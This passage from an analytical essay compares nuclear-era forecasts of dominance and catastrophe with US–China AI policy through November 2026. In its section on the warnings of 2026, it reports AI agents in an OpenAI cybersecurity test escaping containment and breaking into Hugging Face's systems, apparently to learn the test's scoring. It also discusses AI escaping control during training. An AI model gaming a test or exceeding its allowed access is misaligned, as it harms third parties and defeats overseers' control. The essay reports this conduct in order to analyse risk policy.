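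Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further approval. In November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission explosives might become the main factor in military action within a few years. It estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million.

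Spending then rose quickly. In December 1941 the physicist Ernest Lawrence received $400,000 to continue work on one method of separating uranium. A year later Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked for at least $315 million for the project. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion. The MAUD Committee had been right that a bomb would work, but it had estimated that a plant would cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The first bomb was also ready about a year and a half later than the committee had predicted.

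The forecast was not the only reason for this. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* had already recommended an intensified American effort in May 1941, two months before Bush saw the British draft. Roosevelt did not return Bush's November report with his written approval until 19 January 1942, after Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States had entered the war. But the physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians place the real decision at the October meeting, before the attack. Both views can be right if the forecast persuaded Roosevelt to find out whether a bomb was possible and he agreed to pay for one because of the war.

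Fear of a German bomb influenced the American project throughout. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had set aside much of a Berlin institute for uranium research. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that the United States might already be in a race with its enemies (Bush, 1942), and Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). Yet by 1942 Germany had mostly given up on a bomb, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, so for most of the project the United States was racing a rival that had mostly dropped out. The Department of Energy thinks that British discussions of the report, which wasn't meant for the Soviet Union, probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb.

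### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The same project produced a forecast of catastrophe. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might heat more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

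Such a fire spreads only if the burning air produces energy faster than it loses it, so the physicists compared the two rates at different temperatures. Even after deliberately assuming that nitrogen fuses much more easily than it probably does, they found that hot air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), notes that at the most dangerous temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But that temperature was tens of billions of degrees, far beyond what any bomb then under consideration could reach. When Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, they still called for further work because it had little experimental data behind it. Another group repeated the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test,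 and reached the same conclusion.

Compton's limit on acceptable risk comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, about nine times stricter.) By the crossover formula, someone with a limit of three in a million regards the catastrophe as about 333,000 times as bad as winning is good. Compton reportedly said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the risk, which implies that he would have held back even if Germany had gone on to build a bomb.

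It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, wrote in the 1970s that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities." Wellerstein thinks Bethe was tired of the question by then and played down how much concern there had been in 1945.

The worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere did not slow the race. The American physicists settled the question among themselves, and their 1946 report stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler did not like the idea of ruling a burning planet. Neither side knew what the other had concluded. Because the American calculation ruled the danger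 out, the episode can't show what Washington would have done about a risk of, say, 1%.

### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many Americans had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort on a hydrogen bomb. The committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. It expected the bomb to have hundreds of times the explosive power of existing ones and saw no limit to its power except the difficulty of carrying it.

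None of the eight members present supported the effort. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" outweighed any military advantage. They were alarmed by the radioactivity that even a few large explosions might spread around the world. They also argued that building the weapon would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if Moscow used it, America's many atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop such a weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments could probably detect a test and America could punish a violation with its atomic bombs.

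Conant's position had changed since 1941, when the United States had no atomic weapons to counter a German bomb and coming second could have meant defeat. By 1949 it had a stockpile, which made a Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs far less frightening and left more room for moral objections. In the same report, the committee asked for studies of new plants to make more fissionable material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so it did not favour restraint in general.

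David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, passed the advice to President Truman with a memorandum from all five commissioners. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, and his colleagues agreed on almost every factual point:

- The Soviet Union could probably build the weapon in about the same time as the United States.
- American instruments would be able to detect its first test.
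- Hydrogen bombs might not add much to American retaliatory power by 1956.
- If both countries went ahead, the arms race would intensify "in a new way".
- About ten of the bombs might pollute the atmosphere dangerously, though this was only a possibility.

Even so, the commissioners split three to two against building it. Gordon Dean, in the minority, objected that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed. Henry Smyth, in the majority, thought that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The commissioners shared the same forecasts but split because they disagreed about how much harm a temporary Soviet monopoly would do.

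On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). On the same day he ordered the review of military strategy that became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, partly because of the Soviet Union's "possible thermonuclear bomb capability". Fear of coming second clearly mattered, but so did the Communist takeover of China, pressure for the bomb from a congressional committee, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs's confession, days before the announcement, that he had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The largest increase in military spending came only after the Korean War began in June.

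The Soviet programme was already under way. Goncharov, who worked on Soviet hydrogen bombs from 1952, writes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that in September 1945 a physicist proposed using fission bombs to fuse light nuclei. Espionage helped the early research, but many of the important ideas were Soviet. In June 1948 a group that included Andrei Sakharov began designing a weapon.

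Truman's announcement still seems to have had an effect. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that within four days of it, a Soviet committee discussed how to speed up work on the country's own bomb, and that the government adopted a resolution on the bomb on 26 February. The timing suggests a reaction, though the Soviet Union also had other reasons to expand a project that was already promising.

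Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his circle from building the hydrogen bomb, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was a junior scientist at the time and had no direct knowledge of Stalin's thinking, but he had little reason to flatter the Soviet leadership. If he was right, the American committee's majority was wrong to hope that setting an example would limit the race. Fermi and Rabi proposed a mutual pledge instead, which no one tried. Sakharov's view is weaker evidence against their proposal, because a pledge backed by detection and retaliation would have required less trust.

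The physicist Herbert York concluded in the 1970s, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the advisers had been basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited for evidence of a Soviet weapon and still caught up in time, and the dates give his argument some support. The first large American device exploded in November 1952 with a yield of 10 megatons. The Soviet test of August 1953 yielded 400 kilotons, according to *The Soviet Response*, although that bomb, unlike the 1952 American device, was small enough for an aircraft to carry. The United States had already tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel attributed no more than 20% of the Soviet yield to fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb in the megaton range until November 1955.

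Goncharov credits Soviet designers with matching the United States by 1955 despite a four-year American head start. A president who had waited could not have known that the Soviets would need until 1955.

### The missile gap

The next forecast was about who was ahead. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. The Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts that President Eisenhower had appointed, warned in November that by 1959 Soviet missiles might leave the American bomber force almost completely vulnerable. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, when the annual defence budget was about $40 billion. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s.

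Eisenhower was more sceptical than most. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no sign of large missile deployments, though they had covered only part of the country. He did not want to reveal the flights. He rejected most of the panel's programme, including a plan for fallout shelters, and asked Congress for a supplement of about $1.3 billion. The Air Force and leading Democrats still believed in a missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

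Part of the dispute was about what the forecast meant. The early figures were estimates of what the Soviet Union could build if it tried its hardest. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates explained that the agencies were now estimating what it probably would build, which gave much lower numbers. Critics accused the administration of changing the method to hide the gap.

Satellite photographs settled the question of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The first successful film capsule came back in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the episode as a case where openness would have slowed a race, and the evidence from the American side supports them.

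The correction came too late to stop the build-up. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap. In March Kennedy still asked Congress to increase the planned fleet of missile submarines from 19 to 29 and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on submarines.

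In a speech that year McNamara said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union planned to build. He was defending his own record, and there are other explanations for the buildup. Kennedy had promised more missiles, the armed services wanted them, and a crisis over Berlin in the summer of 1961 made cuts unattractive. The new missiles were also harder to destroy on the ground, which was a good reason to buy some of them even without a missile gap.

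Accurate information about the nuclear balance ended the false alarm in Washington, but it also alarmed Moscow. In October 1961 Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric publicly described American superiority, which revealed that Khrushchev had been bluffing and that the Soviet Union was far behind. Historians often explain Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly as an attempt to offset the American lead. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles until it overtook the United States in about 1970.

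### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires in a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues used a simple climate model to estimate the effect on temperature. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, temperatures in the middle of the continents fell to between −15 and −25°C. They also estimated that an attack of only 100 megatons could cause severe cooling if aimed at cities.

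This forecast resembles a forecast of losing control of AI more closely than the earlier ones, because the winner would be in danger too. Even if an attacker destroyed every enemy missile on the ground, its own people could still starve. Sagan argued that the worst effects might begin somewhere between 500 and 2,000 strategic warheads, far fewer than the superpowers had, and urged both to cut their arsenals below that level.

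American and Soviet scientists both studied nuclear winter. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a simulation in Moscow in 1983, and Soviet scientists joined a conference in Washington by satellite that autumn. The two countries' results were not fully independent, because the Moscow team used a simplified version of an American climate model. Soviet officials could also use the theory as propaganda against new American missiles in Europe.

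The nuclear winter forecast became milder in 1986, when the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included the warming effect of the oceans. They found much less cooling and no sharp threshold, although they still thought that failed harvests could kill huge numbers of people. In the climate experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, cooperation depended on a clear threshold. Within three years of the first forecasts, nuclear winter no longer seemed to have one.

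There is some evidence that leaders took the theory of nuclear winter seriously. In a February 1985 New York Times interview, President Reagan recalled that a volcanic eruption had once brought snow in July and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. In 2000, Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that the models made by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

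Other evidence suggests that the nuclear winter theory's influence was limited. Reagan declared in 1982, before most people had heard of the theory, that nobody could win a nuclear war. In March 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible, but told Congress that this strengthened the case for existing policy, including missile defence. The Soviet economy under Gorbachev could not afford the arms race, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster showed him the effects of radioactive fallout more directly. His remark also came long after the events, when he had reason to describe his motives favourably.

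Nuclear arsenals did not shrink soon after the 1983 warning about nuclear winter. By the usual estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew by several thousand warheads between 1983 and 1986, when it peaked at about 40,000, and the American stockpile stayed near 23,000. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles was signed in December 1987 and eliminated 2,692 of them. By then the scientific forecast had become less alarming, the Soviet Union had new leaders, and relations between the two countries had changed greatly. Nuclear winter may have strengthened the resolve of leaders who already wanted cuts, but it probably did not create that wish.

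### How much four famous cases can prove

The table treats the ignition worry separately from the bomb project that produced it.

| Forecast | Who believed it | What followed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive atomic bomb, 1941 | British and American leaders; Soviet intelligence probably learned of it | From $400,000 for one method in 1941 to a request for $315 million a year later | War; fear of Germany; earlier American advice |
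| Burning atmosphere, 1942 | A few physicists, briefly | Calculations, then the test went ahead | The physics ruled it out |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb first, 1949 | Most American officials, who disagreed about what to do | Truman continued the work; Moscow stepped up its own within weeks | Soviet atomic test; China; Fuchs; Soviet work since 1945 |
| Missile gap, 1957 | Air Force and many in Congress; Eisenhower doubted it | Modest increases, then a large build-up even after the correction | Election; Berlin; military demand; safer missiles |
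| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Scientists on both sides; Reagan and Gorbachev to some degree | More Soviet warheads until 1986, then treaties | Soviet economy; Chernobyl; Reagan's earlier views |

Building sped up after all three warnings about a rival's weapons, but this is weaker evidence that the warnings had an effect than it looks. If such warnings made no difference and building sped up half the time anyway, there would still be a 12.5% chance of it speeding up after all three. People also remember these cases because large arsenals or a dangerous crisis followed, while a warning that governments ignored would rarely become famous. For instance, the 1949 committee listed material for radiological weapons among the possible products of new reactors, but the superpowers never raced to build such weapons, and few people now remember the idea.

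The cases are also not independent, because they involve the same technology and mostly the same two rivals, and Conant, Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Teller each appear in more than one. They are better evidence of how a forecast can influence decisions than of how often it does. In the documents from 1941 and 1949, officials gave fear of a rival's weapon as a reason to act. None of the cases involves a forecast of dominance that both rivals trusted. In 1941 the Germans did not share the British estimate, and in 1957 the Soviet leaders knew that the American estimate was false.

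The argument for racing requires a sudden jump, which Katzke and Futerman liken to the arrival of nuclear weapons. But the atomic bomb did not bring lasting dominance. For four years only the United States had one, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A superintelligence might give a country a greater advantage, but that country would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear arsenals, which the United States did not face in 1945.

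Holding back on AI would probably mean giving up more than renouncing the hydrogen bomb would have. The advisers of 1949 knew of no civilian use for the bomb, so the United States would have given up only a weapon, but companies expect to earn a great deal from the systems that might lead to superintelligence. Fermi and Rabi could also rely on instruments to detect a test, while a training run produces no fallout for them to pick up.

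An AI catastrophe could also come earlier, because an AI might escape while its builders were developing it. Nuclear winter would follow only from using the weapons, so the superpowers could keep thousands of them and still avoid it. The closest parallel to the AI risk is the fear that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could check that fear with a calculation about well-understood forces, and Compton reportedly would not accept a risk above three in a million. No comparable calculation exists for losing control of AI. The median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

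## How have the United States and China responded to both forecasts so far?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published a maximum acceptable risk of losing control of AI, like the limit Compton reportedly set for the atomic bomb. But their plans and speeches show which forecast they use to justify their policies. American officials mostly predict that whoever wins the AI race will dominate. Chinese officials talk more about keeping AI under human control, but they also want China to lead in AI.

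### American plans and speeches

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give the project's supplies the highest defence priority. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. The recommendation relied on a dominance forecast and did not mention losing control. President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched his Genesis Mission a year later, but the mission uses AI to speed up scientific research and does not aim to build AGI.

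The White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, in July 2025. It opens by predicting that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This advantage is less decisive than the one Aschenbrenner forecasts, because it comes from having the most customers, developers and data centres, and rivals would keep their nuclear deterrent. The plan proposes more than 90 actions, such as removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and enforcing chip export controls more strictly.

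The plan also acknowledges that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work, and it proposes research on controlling them. But the White House presents this lack of understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, where commanders need predictable systems. In the crossover model, that concern would lower *W*, the value of winning, and leave *D*, the loss from a catastrophe, out of the calculation.

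Vice President JD Vance came closer to weighing the two forecasts against each other. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between the United States and China can end with AI taking over. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He didn't dispute the danger, but he doubted that China would hold back, and in a trust dilemma that doubt prevents restraint.

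Trump has expressed the dominance forecast more bluntly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his September 2026 claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He repeated it at a press conference on 20 November with "SI" in place of "AI", according to Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. His administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. The claim may therefore be about the whole AI industry, and it doesn't show that he expects superintelligence in the sense used by Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks.

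Trump also says that the United States is leading "by a lot". In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large enough lead can take full safety precautions, but Trump has mostly argued against such caution. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements to manage.

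After the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". This suggests much of the prize he has in mind is commercial. A commercial prize is easier to share than military supremacy and would still exist if the two countries agreed to go more slowly.

### Chinese plans and speeches

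Chinese official texts have paired competition with control since at least 2017:

| Text | On competition | On control |
|---|---|---|
| State Council's AI development plan, 2017 | China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Development should be safe, reliable and controllable |
| Position paper on military AI, 2021 | Major powers should not seek "absolute military advantage" | Weapons should stay under human control |
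| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | No country should form exclusive groups to obstruct others | AI should always remain under human control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 | Countries should cooperate openly | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people |
| Xi Jinping's speech to the Politburo, April 2025 | China should mobilise national resources to master advanced chips and basic software | AI brings "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities |

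The 2021 paper describes dominance as seen by a country that fears a rival will achieve it. A national standards committee's 2024 framework contains a plainer forecast of loss of control than anything in the American Action Plan. But the committee listed this danger among many others, such as biased data and leaked secrets, and did not estimate how likely it was.

"Controllable" also has several meanings in Chinese policy. It can mean that people can stop an AI system, that the Communist Party can control what the system tells users, or that China doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. An official who calls for controllable AI may have only one of these in mind, so the phrase is weak evidence of how worried Beijing is about an AI escaping human control.

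Chinese economic policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI first. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This resembles the marathon Jackson describes and fits the suggestion by Abraham and colleagues that China might do fairly well from coming second.

Xi has presented China as the champion of cooperation on AI. In July 2026 he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he offered to help developing nations build their own capabilities. When he met Trump on 19 November, he said the two countries should make sure that AI "remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In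 Military Situations* (2026). The 2023 initiative used almost the same words, so Xi's remark isn't evidence that the events of 2026 changed his mind.

A country that is behind also has reasons to favour open models and shared rules whatever it believes about AI, because open models help it catch up and rules might slow the leader. American officials may therefore be unable to tell from Xi's appeals whether he fears losing control of AI or only losing the race to the United States.

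### Who says there is a race?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or public conduct by Beijing that looks like an attempt to build it first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

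*When the Chips Are Down*, published in April 2026 by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the supposed race. The companies have an interest in the race because officials who fear that China will win are more likely to drop regulations, approve data centres and award contracts. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, called for steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Helberg, the commissioner, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces.

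Rendall and colleagues think some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. They compare these people to earlier interest groups that had privileged information and inflated foreign threats. The Air Force fits this description in the case of the missile gap.

A company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and companies' commercial interests differ. A defence contractor gains if officials see China as a threat, while a chip company gains if they see it as a customer. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as one of America's biggest supporters of selling high-end chips to Beijing.

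Others reply that the competition is real. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports the argument of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute's main example is Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues place the announcement shortly after the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but Wu made it in September, so he was not taking advantage of the call. His plan still shows that a leading Chinese company has the same goal as its American rivals.

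Alibaba also sells computing power, so Wu had a commercial reason to promise a lot of it. His plan is good evidence of competition between companies but weaker evidence that the Chinese state is sprinting for a decisive advantage. Both sides in the dispute could be right, since one is mostly describing an industry and the other a government programme.

China's chip purchases are partial evidence of whether Beijing believes that a lead of a few months would decide everything. If it did, it would want every good chip it could buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That choice makes sense for a government that expects a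 long contest and wants to avoid relying on its rival. But Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in overseas data centres, so the low H200 orders may understate their demand for advanced chips.

The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Trump allowed the H200 sales, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that his government was not always trying to get ahead of China. They warn that China may still start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing, as the sceptical country does in the RAND model.

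### The warnings of 2026

The most concrete evidence so far for the loss-of-control forecast came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI could still stop them, but they had got out of a test environment meant to contain them.

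Industry employees then called for a slower pace in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei, who had proposed the entente strategy, did the same in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest outside evaluators, as a way to detect cheating sooner.

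OpenAI, a leading developer, paused parts of its training in August and again in September in response to evidence about control. But OpenAI chose these pauses and could end them itself, and other companies kept training. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a government would stop a national programme while its rival continued.

Trump first played down the calls for a slowdown and said that AI needed a smart president more than it needed regulation. At the end of September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and a company could honour it fully without slowing the training of its next model.

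Warnings continued on 22 November, when Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Republican losses in the midterm elections may make the Congress that takes office in January 2027 more willing to legislate than the current one.

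Beijing hasn't announced a comparable change. It already had language about human control, and it could regard the Hugging Face incident as an American failure. If Chinese leaders have raised their estimate of the danger, they haven't explained why in a way Washington could check.

### The US–China dialogue

The clearest joint response has been a series of talks. The two governments discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, the subject returned in trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that officials had held a first AI dialogue during the latest round. Economic officials led it, Bessent for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China.

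During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two countries formally established the dialogue and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Otherwise the texts are nearly identical, and both describe the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing didn't use it in its announcement.

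The announcement followed weeks of public alarm about AI, so the warnings may have helped bring it about. The trade talks and the state visit would also explain it, since both governments needed something to announce. Neither the American nor the Chinese text includes a forecast of either kind or any limit on AI development.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, while still competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests could matter a great deal for *p*, the chance that an AI escapes control. If both governments ran the same test on their best models and saw the same alarming result, each would have reason to believe the danger and to expect the other to believe it too. But if they shared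 the methods and kept the results secret, neither would learn what the other had found.

The incident channel would be useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, and the laboratory took a week to realise they were its own. Chinese officials might spend that week preparing to retaliate for what looked like a deliberate attack. An early message could prevent that, if they believed it. But a government could also use the channel to pass off real sabotage as an accident, so its value depends on whether the other side can check the explanation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

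According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a further understanding at their Shenzhen meeting that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

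Even a precise version of this rule would not address most of the loss-of-control danger. It would reduce the chance that a faulty military system starts or widens a war. But it would not apply to an AI that escaped from a company's laboratory during training, because that AI would not have been making a military decision.

Bessent told CNBC that the superintelligence race and the military safeguards were two very different matters, and that the United States must stay ahead in the race. Competition can be separated from safety under the military rule, because both armies can keep commanders in charge while they compete, but not in the case of superintelligence, where the same project would produce both the advantage and the danger.

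The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned or what it produced. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri suggested in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the governments use the meeting to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would go further than a channel for reporting accidents, but they would still miss systems that cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did during a test.

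### Chips and computing power

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and that smuggling would supply another 7%. The Straits Times reports that American officials are now targeting both rentals and smuggling.

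If the rules closed both routes completely and China found no substitute, it would have nearly 40% less advanced computing power than forecast. In the effort contest, a 40% cut in one side's effort would raise an evenly matched rival's chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%. The real effect will probably be smaller, because enforcement is never complete and China is building its own chips. The contest also began with the United States ahead, so this calculation shows only how export controls can work as a form of racing.

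Supporters of the restrictions could answer that a longer American lead makes AI safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety level is the gap between the two sides divided by their enmity. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, the safety level is 0.25. If the restrictions double the gap, it rises to 0.5, but if they also double the enmity, it stays at 0.25. China's commerce ministry called the restrictions a violation of what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, so enmity may not stay the same.

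The timing of the restrictions makes it hard to attribute them to either forecast. They followed the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections and reports of an alleged Chinese spy close to Huang, both of which strengthened officials who wanted a harder line on China. Bessent justified the American lead by saying that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that American laboratories provided the best defence. This argument concerns present dangers from a rival and would support the same policy even if nobody expected AGI.

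Beijing has held back so far. On 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. Manufacturers need these materials for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient but still had many options. Xi has reasons for patience that have little to do with AI, including a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

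Neither government has ordered its developers to slow down. Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, show AI systems taking on much more of the company's research between early 2026 and August, while the warnings grew louder.
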